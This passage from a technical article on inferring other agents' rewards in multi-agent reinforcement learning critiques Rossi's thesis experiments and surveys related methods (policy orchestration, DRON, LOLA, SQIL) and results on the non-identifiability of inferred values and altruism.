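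The learner doesn't look at how well the partner is actually doing in either version, whereas it did in the pot game, when we used the partner's payoff at the last step.

| What the learner evaluates | Positive β | Negative β |
|---|---|---|
| Its own position, as the partner would value it if they swapped places | Adopts the partner's values | Avoids what the partner would choose in its place |
| Its own position, by how much the partner wants to be there | Competes for the same places | Leaves those places to the partner |
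| The partner's actual situation | Helps the partner | Harms the partner |

The difference between adopting and helping also matters in the pot game. Suppose the partner always takes at the sixth step. A learner that adopts the partner's preference for taking will take too, and each player gets 5. A learner that values the partner's payoff will pass, which gives the partner 7 and still leaves the learner with 5. Rossi expects a positive β in this game to make the learner cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, so she means adoption.

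Rotating the grid works because the two halves are mirror images. In a negotiation between a buyer and a seller, no rotation puts one in the other's place, so someone would have to decide what the buyer's preferences mean for a seller.

### Switching between two policies

A learner can train a separate policy on each of two rewards and switch between the policies, rather than adding the rewards together. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system, built for Pac-Man, a maze game where the player eats dots and avoids ghosts. A later version appeared as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019).

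In Pac-Man, certain capsules make the ghosts edible for a short time, and eating a ghost earns 200 points. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the agent to learn from examples not to eat ghosts. They generated 100 games with a program that avoided eating ghosts, and replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error. An IRL algorithm then used these games to infer a reward with a large negative weight on eating ghosts.

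The task policy maximises the game score, and the value-following policy maximises the inferred reward. At each step, an orchestrator picks one of them to make the next move. The orchestrator is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that chooses repeatedly between a few options, given a description of the situation, and learns from the results. Here the description is the distance to the nearest edible ghost. The orchestrator's own reward is

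w × (inferred reward + γ × inferred value of next state) + (1 − w) × (game reward + γ × game value of next state)

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The two "values" are the long-run rewards that each policy expects from the next state. Without them, the orchestrator would ignore everything after the current move.

For moderate values of w, the orchestrator learned to use the task policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, then the value-following policy until the ghosts became dangerous again.

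The main reason for this design was to let a person watching see which policy is making each move. A learner trained on a blended reward has a single policy, so nobody can tell whether a given move serves the game or the partner. The separate task policy also helps when the demonstrations show what to avoid but not how to play well. Over 100 games each, the task policy averaged 1,676 points, while the value-following policy averaged 1,269 and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.

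However, the switch doesn't remove the problem of scale, since the orchestrator's reward is also a weighted sum. Noothigattu and colleagues multiplied the inferred weights by a constant so that their absolute values added up to about the same total as those of the game's rewards. This makes the two rewards comparable in size, but the constant is a convention and doesn't measure how much the demonstrator cared.

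After this rescaling, eating a ghost lowers the inferred reward by about 930 and adds 200 to the game reward. If we count only these immediate rewards, the two balance at w = 200/1,130, or about 0.18. In the experiment, the agent ate many ghosts when w was 0.215 or less and almost none when w was above 0.22. The small difference may be due to long-run values, which this calculation leaves out. The change was as sudden as the one in the pot game, but it came at a very different point. In Rossi's rule, w = 0.22 corresponds to β ≈ 0.28, while the threshold at the last step of the pot game was 1.

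A switch also can't produce a compromise that neither policy would choose. Suppose turning left is worth 10 in game reward and 0 in inferred reward, turning right is worth 0 in game reward and 10 in inferred reward, and going straight is worth 8 in both. With equal weights, going straight is best, and a learner with a blended reward would choose it. But if one policy always turns left and the other always turns right, the orchestrator can only choose left or right.

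The problem of viewpoint doesn't arise in this experiment because the demonstrator and the learner both play as Pac-Man. It would arise if the learner took its examples from a ghost. The two policies don't completely separate the task from the values, because the demonstrator was also trying to eat dots and win, so the inferred reward gives those positive weights too. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) expresses reservations about calling the policy based on the inferred reward "ethical", since in Pac-Man that label is based on the agent not eating ghosts.

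### Encoding the other player in the network

A learner can also adapt to another player without inferring rewards. If the other player's policy never changes, ordinary Q-learning is enough, because the player is then part of the environment with fixed probabilities. This fails when the other player changes its style or the learner meets many different players.

For these cases, He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed the deep reinforcement opponent network (DRON). It is a DQN with a second network that reads a summary of the other player's past behaviour, such as how often it has approached the learner. The simpler version joins the outputs of the two networks and computes Q-values from both. The other version has several "experts", each with its own Q-values, and uses the summary to decide how much weight each expert gets:

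Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w_K Q_K

The weights add up to 1. An expert can specialise in one style of play, and nobody has to label the styles in advance.

He and colleagues tested this on a simple football game in which the opponent randomly chose to attack or defend at the start of each match. The table gives average rewards, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The first two rows are for DQNs that trained against only one style.

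| Learner | Against attackers | Against defenders |
|---|---|---|
| DQN trained on attackers only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| DQN trained on defenders only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| DQN trained on both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, joined networks | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

DRON recovered most of what the ordinary DQN lost against attackers and did only very slightly worse against defenders. In a quiz where the first correct answer scores, the version of DRON with experts earned 1.29 points per question, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary DQN. On one example question, it usually answered just before its opponent would have, but waited longer once the opponent had answered wrongly and could no longer compete.

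He et al. raise two objections to explicit models of an opponent, which would include Rossi's inferred rewards. Such a model may need a very large number of examples before it is useful, and how to use its predictions reliably when learning a policy isn't always clear. The difficulty of choosing β illustrates the second problem. DRON avoids this problem by jointly learning a description of the opponent and a response to it.

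But DRON learns only what helps the learner win. Its description of the opponent is a list of activations in a neural network, which a person can't read as a set of preferences. It has no setting like β that would make the learner help the other player at its own expense. *BRExIt* (2022), a later work on opponent modelling, points out that DRON also relies on people to choose what goes into the summary.

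### Anticipating how the other player will learn

If the other player is learning too, the learner's behaviour now affects what the other will do later. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, changed the learning rule to account for this. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the other player will adjust its policy a little in whatever direction increases its own reward. The learner then adjusts its own policy to do well after that change.

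Let x be a number that controls the learner's policy and y one that controls the other player's. V₁ and V₂ are their long-run rewards, which depend on both x and y. An ordinary learner changes x in proportion to ∂V₁/∂x, the effect of x on its own reward. LOLA adds a term:

change in x = δ × ∂V₁/∂x + δη × ∂V₁/∂y × ∂²V₂/∂x∂y

δ and η are the step sizes of the learner and the other player. The last factor measures how a change in x alters the direction of the other player's learning, and ∂V₁/∂y measures how much the learner gains from the resulting change in y. Real policies have many parameters, so the derivatives become vectors and matrices.

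Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives each −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, so they almost always defected. Two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and in most cases learned tit-for-tat, where a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. They cooperated because each could make the other worse off for defecting, not because either valued the other's reward.

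The same ability can give a LOLA learner an advantage. Against an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28, while the ordinary learner averaged −1.54. Both did better than two ordinary learners would have, but the LOLA learner gained more.

The basic version of LOLA needs direct access to the other player's policy, and results are worse when the learner has to estimate that policy from observed moves. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour, LOLA learners picked their own colour about 80% of the time with direct access and about 60% without it.

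The assumption about how the other player learns can also be wrong. A partner with a fixed script, like those in Rossi's experiments, never makes the adjustment that LOLA predicts. Two LOLA learners are also wrong about each other, since each treats the other as an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that it can push the players away from policies where ordinary learning would have settled. *LOQA* (2024) describes several attempts to fix this. One of them, stable opponent shaping, mixes LOLA with a more cautious rule with stronger convergence guarantees.

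LOLA's extra term also contains V₂, the other player's long-run reward. Foerster and colleagues estimate the other player's policy in some of their experiments, but they take its rewards from the game. A learner that can't observe those rewards could use an estimate from IRL instead. It would then face the scale problem again, because doubling the inferred reward doubles the extra term.

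## What tests in two small games showed

Rossi tested her learner in the pot game and in Apple Picking for her 2019/2020 master's thesis. She ran almost every setting ten times and averaged the results. She compared her learner with a plain DQN, which is the same learner with β = 0. In most tests the other player followed a fixed script.

### The pot game against a scripted partner

The full payoffs include a penalty of 1 for each player if both take at the same step.

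| Step | Pot | Only one takes (taker, other) | Both take | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2, 0 | 0 each | Game continues |
| 2 | 4 | 3, 1 | 1 each | Game continues |
| 3 | 6 | 4, 2 | 2 each | Game continues |
| 4 | 8 | 5, 3 | 3 each | Game continues |
| 5 | 10 | 6, 4 | 4 each | Game continues |
| 6 | 12 | 7, 5 | 5 each | 6 each |

If the other player is going to take at some step, the best reply is to take one step earlier, which earns 1 more than waiting. The same reasoning applies to the other player, and repeating it leads back to the first step. In equilibrium, somebody therefore takes immediately, although both players could have had 6.

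Rossi first ran the plain DQN against two scripts, one that always passes and one that passes until the sixth step and then takes. Against the first, the DQN learned within about 1,000 games to take at the sixth step, which pays 7, the most anyone can get. Against the second, its scores fluctuated for about 13,000 games before settling near 6, and in eight of the ten runs it ended up taking at the fifth step.

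She then added the inferred reward. With β = 5, the learner's average payoff against the partner who always passed fell from 7 to about 6. She reads this as cooperation, because two players who pass throughout get 6 each. However, a learner that takes at the fifth step also gets 6, and the average would be 6 if the learner got 7 in half of the runs and 5 in the other half. The thesis reports the learned policies for some settings but not for this one. The partner's average payoff would have helped show whether the players cooperated, since the partner gets 6 if both pass throughout and 4 if the learner takes at the fifth step.

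Mutual passing is probably the right interpretation. The learner would stop a step early only if the inferred reward made the sixth step look bad for a partner who was always willing to go there.

For exploitation, Rossi tried values of β between 0 and −5. Against the partner who always passed, only β = −2.7 made the score rise faster than the plain DQN's, but only slightly, and the score was much less stable afterwards. Against the last-step taker, the learner with β = −2.5 improved faster at first but ended with about the same result, again taking at the fifth step in eight out of ten runs. Rossi finds it noteworthy that the two best values are so close, but she picked each from several noisy curves, one of which would have looked best even if β had made no difference.

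The thesis does not list the weights of the inferred reward, but we can use these results to check it. Suppose the reward is the partner's payoff times a scale s. At β = −2.7, waiting one more step would gain the learner 1 and lose it 2.7 × s. If s were above about 0.37, the learner would take 2 at the first step, and its score could not have kept up with the plain DQN's. At β = 5, the learner would pass at the sixth step only if s were above 0.2. Both results are therefore compatible with a reward proportional to the partner's payoff, but only if s is in the narrow range between 0.2 and about 0.37.

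Rossi concludes that cooperation is easier to encourage than exploitation, and suggests that a weighted sum may be too crude a way to combine the two rewards. But the comparison was uneven. A DQN was already getting the maximum score of 7, so the learner could exploit the partner better only by being faster. The learner's score had to fall for it to count as cooperating, and many kinds of interference with a learner's reward will lower its score.

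### Twenty players at once

Rossi also put 20 agents in a tournament where everyone played everyone else. Each pair played 50 games per round, for 20 rounds. The reward-inferring learners all used β = 5. She tried eight populations:

| Plain DQNs | Reward-inferring learners | Always pass | Take at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
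| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

After each round, she sorted the agents' policies into four groups: always passing, taking at the first step, taking at the last step, and everything else. As the number of learners grew, average rewards fell and varied more, and the population drifted towards taking at the first step. She suggests that the growing instability of learning favours this equilibrium.

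A simpler explanation is that each added learner replaced a scripted player, usually one who always passed and so made waiting worthwhile. Once most players are learners, some take at the sixth step, others learn to take at the fifth, and so on back to the first. These tests can't separate the two explanations, because adding learners also meant removing players who always passed.

They also can't show whether inferring rewards slowed the drift or sped it up, because the only population without reward-inferring learners had a single plain DQN. A fair comparison would need, for example, ten plain DQNs among ten players who always pass.

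Replacing half of the passing players with scripted defectors, which wait until the sixth and last step to take, lowered the average reward and led more learners to defect. Rossi says that taking immediately is the plain DQN's best policy against defectors, while the reward-inferring learners align with the defectors' strategy. Neither explanation fits the payoffs. The best reply to these defectors is to take at the fifth step, which earns a reward of 6, while taking at the first step earns only 2. A learner that copied the defectors would take at the sixth step and get 5. The learners were more likely reacting to one another.

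A learner with a positive β should still defect more when more of its partners defect, because β does not define what counts as good behaviour.

The tournament's design may also have blurred the inferred values. The four numbers in the state don't identify the partner, so a learner had to use one policy for all 19 partners. The demonstration buffer fills after 50 games, the same number that a pair played in each round. If a learner kept a single buffer and played those 50 games in a row, it would have recomputed its weights just as it changed partners, and then applied each partner's inferred values to the next one. Rossi lists separate policies for different types of partner as future work.

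### Picking apples

Apple Picking is a simplified version of Gathering. Rossi left out the regrowing apples and the beam that players can use to remove each other for a while. An agent can move up, down, left or right. Besides the small penalty for entering an empty cell, it loses 0.1 for bumping into the other agent and 0.25 for trying to leave the grid. Rossi counts a policy as cooperative if the agent collects only the three apples on its own side.

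Apple Picking is hardly a social dilemma, though she chose it as one. The six apples are worth 60 in total however the agents divide them, so two agents who grab what they can get about as much together as two who keep to their own side, apart from small differences in movement penalties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, players who both defect get only a third of what they could have had. Apple Picking therefore tests whether a learner will leave something for its partner, but it shows little about whether two agents can escape a bad equilibrium.

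The scripted partner picks up an apple on its first move, so the learner can collect at most five. In seven of ten runs, the plain DQN settled on a route that cleared the grid, and the most common of these routes collected all five apples. In the other three runs, it had not settled on a route that cleared the grid.

#### Which features to use

Before the main tests, Rossi compared two sets of features for the inferred reward. The hand-made set consisted of the number of apples left, the distance to the nearest apple, and four numbers for its direction. The other set was the raw state, the contents of the 16 cells. She ran each set once at each of β = 1, 2.5 and 5. The raw features did clearly better, with scores comparable to the plain DQN's. The highest β seemed to lower scores.

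The features designed for the task did worse, possibly because they don't record which half of the grid an apple is in. No set of weights on them can represent a partner who collects apples on only one side. The raw features can, because they give each cell its own weight. But that weight is the same whether the cell contains an apple or the partner, which makes it hard for the learner to distinguish a partner who likes a place from one who likes the apple there. Each setting was run only once, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

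#### Three ways of using the partner's reward

In the main tests, the learner played 8,000 games per run. When it rotated the grid to adopt the partner's values from its own corner, the best setting was β = 2.5. Only three of the ten runs at that setting ended with a route that finished the game. In two runs, the learner followed an exact mirror image of the partner's route and took only its own three apples.

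Early trials without the rotation went badly. The partner always walks the same route, far from the learner's starting corner, so there was no evidence for the inferred reward in the states where the learner began. For these tests, Rossi changed the learner to use the inferred reward only in states that appeared in the partner's record, and the environment reward alone everywhere else.

At β = 1.5, which should draw the learner to the partner's apples, six runs finished the game. Their most common route closely resembled the partner's route but also collected one of the partner's apples. This is less exploitative than the plain DQN, which collected five apples, including two from the partner's side. At β = −1.5, which should keep the learner on its own side, only one run finished the game, and its route looked cooperative.

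Average rewards were below the plain DQN's in all of these tests. This is a failure for a learner meant to exploit its partner, but partly a sign of success for one meant to share, since leaving two apples to the partner lowers its own reward by 20.

### How much ten runs can establish

The table shows how many runs finished the game in each setting, with a 95% confidence interval for the underlying completion rate calculated from these counts.

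| Setting | β | Runs that finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 0 | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |
| Rotated grid | 2.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Unrotated grid | 1.5 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Unrotated grid | −1.5 | 1 of 10 | 0–45% |

The intervals are wide and overlap. If β made no difference, the probability of a gap as large as seven against three would be about 18% by Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts. For seven against one, the probability would be about 2%, but this was one of several values of β that Rossi tried. It seems likely that the inferred reward made learning less reliable, as she concludes, but we can't say by how much.

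Something in the partner's record must have influenced the learner in the runs where it copied the partner's route. We have no reason to expect a plain DQN to settle on a route that leaves two reachable apples behind, let alone one that matches the partner's move for move. This makes the copied routes stronger evidence than their count alone, since two copies in ten runs against none in ten could easily be chance.

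Ten runs was normal for the time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that 3 to 10 runs were usual. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games and resampled the scores to see what smaller experiments would have shown. A reliable median score needed 50 to 100 runs. Few researchers can do that many, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in this field, says trustworthy confidence intervals need at least 100 runs for each algorithm in each environment.

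*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how misleading a small sample can be. The researchers ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed only in their random seeds, but a standard test found a significant difference between their averages (p = 0.0016).

These tasks were much harder than the pot game, where the plain DQN's average hardly moved from 7. Ten runs are probably enough to trust the fall from 7 to 6 at β = 5, but they are too few to trust the slightly faster start at β = −2.7.

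### Would a simpler bonus have worked as well?

The copied routes show that the partner's record influenced the learner. Rossi calls them "clear evidence" that her learner was properly inferring and using the partner's values, but a fixed bonus for being in any recorded state would also draw the learner along the partner's route on the rotated grid. On the unrotated grid, a positive bonus would attract it to the partner's side and a negative one would keep it away. The unrotated version is already close to using such a bonus, because it ignores the inferred reward outside the partner's recorded states.

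*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) is good evidence that such a bonus can work for imitation. It gave a learner a reward of 1 for taking the demonstrated action in a demonstrated state, and 0 for everything else. The demonstrations went into the learner's replay buffer with a reward of 1, its own experience went in with a reward of 0, and half of each training batch came from each. This gave the learner an incentive to return to demonstrated states when it strayed from them, which a behavioural clone lacks.

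Reddy and colleagues tested this method on four image-based games, including Pong and a racing game, and on three simulated control tasks. It did better than behavioural cloning and about as well as generative adversarial imitation learning, which learns its reward. They conclude that constant rewards can be as effective as learned ones. Their learner had no reward of its own, so the result doesn't directly apply to a blended reward. But it does make the fixed bonus a serious rival explanation for Rossi's results, and Rossi's only baseline, the plain DQN, can't rule it out.

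Two other baselines would have helped. A learner with random weights in place of the inferred ones would show how much of the change came from disturbing the reward. A learner that received the partner's actual payoff, multiplied by β, would show how much the method loses by estimating that payoff. The experimenter could also move the apples after training to test whether the learner had inferred what its partner values or only which cells to favor. A learner that follows a bonus for certain cells would keep going to those cells, while one that had learned that its partner wants apples would expect the partner to go to their new locations. Rossi's learner might well fail this test, since it assigns its weights to cells.

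A deeper problem is that the partner in Apple Picking follows a script and has no reward function, so there is no correct answer to compare with the learner's estimate. It repeats a fixed sequence of moves and would walk the same route if there were no apples. A partner trained on a known reward would have allowed a direct check. Rossi acknowledges that she could have tried other scripts, such as tit-for-tat in the pot game, and that she did not study in detail how two reward-inferring learners play each other.

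*Norm Inference in Social Dilemmas*, a later thesis from the same university with the same supervisor, comes closer to this. Biancacci trained agents in a larger apple-gathering game where apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby. She divided the map into two private areas and confined each expert agent to its own. She then inferred a reward from the experts' behaviour with adversarial IRL, which trains a network to tell an expert's behaviour from other behaviour.

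Biancacci examined both the inferred reward and the policy it produced. When she ran an agent that ignored the boundary, the inferred reward was mostly positive in the permitted area and always negative in the forbidden one. She also inferred a second reward from that agent and used the differences between the two to train a classifier that flags violations. An agent that moved at random, but chose again whenever the classifier flagged a move, took far fewer apples from the wrong area.

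This is better evidence that an inferred reward can contain a rule, because the experimenter knew the rule and could look for it. However, a bonus for familiar places would produce a similar pattern, since the experts never visited the forbidden area. As Biancacci notes, an observer could conclude from their behaviour that crossing the wall is itself a violation, when the rule may only forbid gathering apples beyond it.

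## Why the same behaviour fits different values

Biancacci's wall is one example of how different values can produce the same behaviour. Watching her experts for longer wouldn't show whether the rule forbids crossing the wall or only gathering apples on the other side, because the experts would behave the same way under either rule. The uncertainty from having seen only five games is different because it shrinks as the record grows.

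### Zero, and rewards in disguise

Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. If every outcome has the same reward, every policy is optimal, including the one the learner observed.

The best reply is to assume that the agent chooses noisily. Maximum entropy IRL and the step-by-step model of choice called Boltzmann rationality both assume this. In both models, an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to favour one action over another, so in the one-move sharing game it would share about half the time. A player who shares in 40 games out of 50 therefore almost certainly has some preference.

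Noise doesn't help with potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, with zero for the end of the game. Then change the reward for each move:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The agent gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on leaving. Over a whole run, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so the best policy stays the same.

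For example, suppose a player in the pot game cares only about money and doesn't discount. Let the potential be half the pot.

| What happens | Reward of a player who wants money | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass before the sixth step | 0 | 1 |
| The player takes alone | Half the pot + 1 | 1 |
| The other player takes alone | Half the pot − 1 | −1 |
| Both take | Half the pot − 1 | −1 |
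| Both pass at the sixth step | 6 | 0 |

The shaped reward always totals the money minus 1, so a player with this reward would behave identically to one whose reward is the money, against any opponent, and would make the same mistakes equally often. This holds even though the shaped reward seems to describe a sociable player who enjoys every round of mutual passing.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists every change to a reward that leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. Besides shaping, we can multiply the reward by a positive number, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning may value any ticket at 1, or a winning ticket at 10 and a losing one at 0.

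If the learner's noisy model of the agent is correct, the learner can be wrong about the reward only in these ways. The inferred reward then ranks every policy as the true reward does, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless for planning in the same game with the same discount factor.

This ambiguity matters when conditions change. If the chance of winning the lottery rises to one in two, the ticket is still worth 1 to the person who likes tickets, but it is now worth 5 to the person who wants to win. With shaping, the problem arises when the discount factor changes. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the partner always passes. A player who wants money gets 2 by taking at the first step and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 by waiting one step, so it takes immediately. The sociable player gets 1 by taking and 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 by waiting one step, so it waits.

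A learner can reduce this kind of ambiguity by watching the agent under different rules, such as lotteries with different odds. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports a result by Amin and Singh that if the learner sees optimal behaviour in a class of environments covering all possible transition probabilities, it can infer the reward up to an added constant and a positive multiplier. These don't change what is optimal for the observed agent, but both can matter when the learner combines the inferred reward with its own.

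### When a wrong planner hides a wrong reward

So far the learner has known how the agent turns its preferences into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the part of the agent that does this its planner. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward produce together.

For any reward and any behaviour, there is some planner, or rule for turning rewards into actions, that would produce that behaviour from that reward. A player who shares in every game may like sharing and pick what it likes best. It could also hate sharing and always pick what it likes least, or have no preferences and share out of habit.

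Watching the player in new games doesn't help us identify the player's values. If we reverse both the reward and the planner, so that the player seeks what it dislikes, the predicted behaviour is the same in every possible environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its values. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation that the agent does what it does and wants nothing is even simpler, since it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour.

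An explanation that people would accept must also include which choices were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of these people's preferences would have to include how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

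The claim that reasonable explanations are more complex is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. It also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is short. The argument about minus signs seems much harder to avoid by changing the language, because any ordinary language can express a reversal briefly.

The best response to this problem is to make assumptions about how people go wrong. Owain Evans and others inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Hula, Montague and Dayan had agents in simple economic games infer how impulsive their opponents were and how far ahead those opponents planned. This approach can work because the learner considers only a few kinds of planner, none of which seeks outcomes it dislikes.

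Armstrong and Mindermann agree that such assumptions are necessary. They call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as a sensible preference or a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of these assumptions. But they don't always agree. If a player takes 2 at the first step of the pot game, one observer may think it is cautious and another may think it didn't understand the game.

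### Agents whose plans change

We can work out the ambiguity in detail for one human bias, impatience. The usual IRL algorithms assume exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), describes people better.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the difference with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, more than the 0 for going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

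What the agent does depends on how it deals with this reversal:

- A resolute agent follows its original plan, so it buys a membership and exercises.
- A naive agent buys a membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't exercise, so it doesn't buy one.

With exponential discounting, the three kinds of agent would behave the same way, because their preferences would never reverse. A learner that assumes exponential discounting would therefore misunderstand the naive agent, which pays 1 and goes home. That is never the best choice under the true rewards, so the learner would have to conclude that the agent likes having a membership.

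Skalse and Abate prove that a learner can't resolve this ambiguity even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how the agent discounts. Suppose an agent acts in a game of limited length where its actions affect which states it reaches. For any reward the agent might have, a different reward would produce exactly the same behaviour in this agent but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the agent's discounting and exponential discounting give the next step the same weight relative to the present.

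An assistant therefore couldn't tell from a gym member's behaviour in this one setting what the member would do with consistent preferences. However, the theorem shows only that a misleading alternative exists, not that it is plausible. The learner can still predict what the same agent will do in the same setting, because all the remaining rewards imply the same behaviour there.

The learner's model of the agent is usually wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe which errors the standard models tolerate. The assumption that the agent is optimal is highly sensitive to error, Boltzmann rationality tolerates at least moderate errors, and maximum causal entropy is in between. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

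The sensitivity to transition probabilities is a problem for a learner like Rossi's, because these probabilities depend partly on the learner's own policy, which changes during training. The early games in the record may therefore reflect probabilities that no longer hold. Replacing the record every 50 games limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The 2023 analysis only distinguished rewards equivalent to the true one from those that weren't. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate also measure how far apart two rewards are. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for sharing are almost equal but lead to opposite behaviour. They therefore use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that even a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred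 reward.

A more accurate model of the agent can help, but they don't expect anyone to build a perfect model of human behaviour. As with Bayesian IRL, a larger record of behaviour won't correct a wrong model.

### Self-interest, care or spite

When an action affects someone else, the learner also has to work out whose payoff motivated the agent. Suppose the observed agent can either share, which gives it 2 and the other player 5, or keep, which gives it 3 and the other player 1.

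Let a be the agent's altruism weight, the value it places on the other's payoff relative to its own, and let b be the pleasure it gets from sharing itself. It shares if

2 + 5a + b > 3 + a

which simplifies to 4a + b > 1. If sharing gives it no pleasure, its altruism weight must be above 0.25. But if it doesn't care about the other player at all, a private liking for sharing worth more than 1 explains the same choice.

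Keeping is ambiguous too. An agent with a = 0 and b = 0 keeps because 3 is more than 2. An agent with a = −1 also keeps, partly because it wants the other player to get less.

We can separate these motives by changing what the other player receives. Suppose sharing now gives the other player 0, while all other payoffs stay the same. The agent then shares if b − a > 1. An agent that shared only because it cared about the other player will now keep, since sharing would make both worse off, while an agent that shared only because it likes sharing will still share.

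The table shows what we can infer from each combination of choices, assuming the agent makes no mistakes.

| When sharing gives the other 5 | When sharing gives the other 0 | What we can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Keeps | It cares about the other player (a > 0) |
| Shares | Shares | It likes sharing (b > 1), but a could be positive or negative |
| Keeps | Shares | It wants the other player to do badly (a < 0) |
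| Keeps | Keeps | a could be positive or negative |

An agent that shares both times could even be spiteful. With a = −1 and b = 6, it enjoys sharing enough to put up with the other player's gain.

If the agent makes mistakes, we need to see each choice many times. Suppose it shares 95% of the time when sharing gives the other player 5, and 12% of the time when sharing gives 0. This fits an agent with a rationality parameter of λ = 1, an altruism weight of a = 1 and no liking for sharing (b = 0). It also fits a more reliable agent with λ = 2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. We can tell them apart by letting the agent choose between 3 and 2 for itself, with no effect on anyone else. The less reliable agent picks 3 about 73% of the time, and the more reliable one about 88%.

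Here an experimenter can set the payoffs to isolate one motive at a time. A learner with only records of ordinary play has to find situations that happen to isolate a motive. An agent that wants to seem generous could also share in both cases because somebody is watching.

### Watching the same agents in different company

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use changes of partner to separate these motives. In their model, each agent has an intrinsic reward r, which depends on the state and on its own action, and an altruism weight a. In a group of n agents, the total reward of agent i is

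Rᵢ = rᵢ + aᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' intrinsic rewards)

If every agent has a = −1, the rewards add up to zero and the group is in pure conflict. If every agent has a = n − 1, they all have the same reward.

The model assumes that the agents know one another's intrinsic rewards. It also assumes that each agent applies one altruism weight to everyone else, so it can't describe a person who is kind to friends and hostile to rivals. The proofs also assume that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, where each agent chooses with Boltzmann noise and takes the others' policies into account. Villin and Dimitrakakis treat this equilibrium as unique for given rewards, but coordination games can have several such equilibria when the players choose with little noise.

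They show that watching a single group leaves intrinsic rewards ambiguous up to shaping, even if the learner knows every altruism weight. They then prove that watching several groups can remove this ambiguity. Suppose there is one more agent than the game needs, and the learner sees each agent in two different groups. If each agent's actions have sufficiently different effects in its two groups, the learner can recover everyone's altruism weight exactly and everyone's intrinsic rewards up to a constant.

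This works for the same reason as changing the payoff in the sharing example. A wrong altruism weight changes how an agent should respond to its partners' rewards. The learner may be able to compensate with one set of partners by adjusting its estimate of the agent's intrinsic reward, but the same adjustment won't work with another set. In a two-player game, three agents playing in all three possible pairs can be enough. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows the agents' policies perfectly, and Villin and Dimitrakakis admit that its condition on the groups is hard to check in practice.

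#### Two ways to estimate the rewards

Two Bayesian methods are designed for limited data. The direct method proposes rewards and altruism weights, computes the equilibrium they would lead to, and checks how well that equilibrium explains the recorded interactions. This method is slow because it computes an equilibrium for each proposal.

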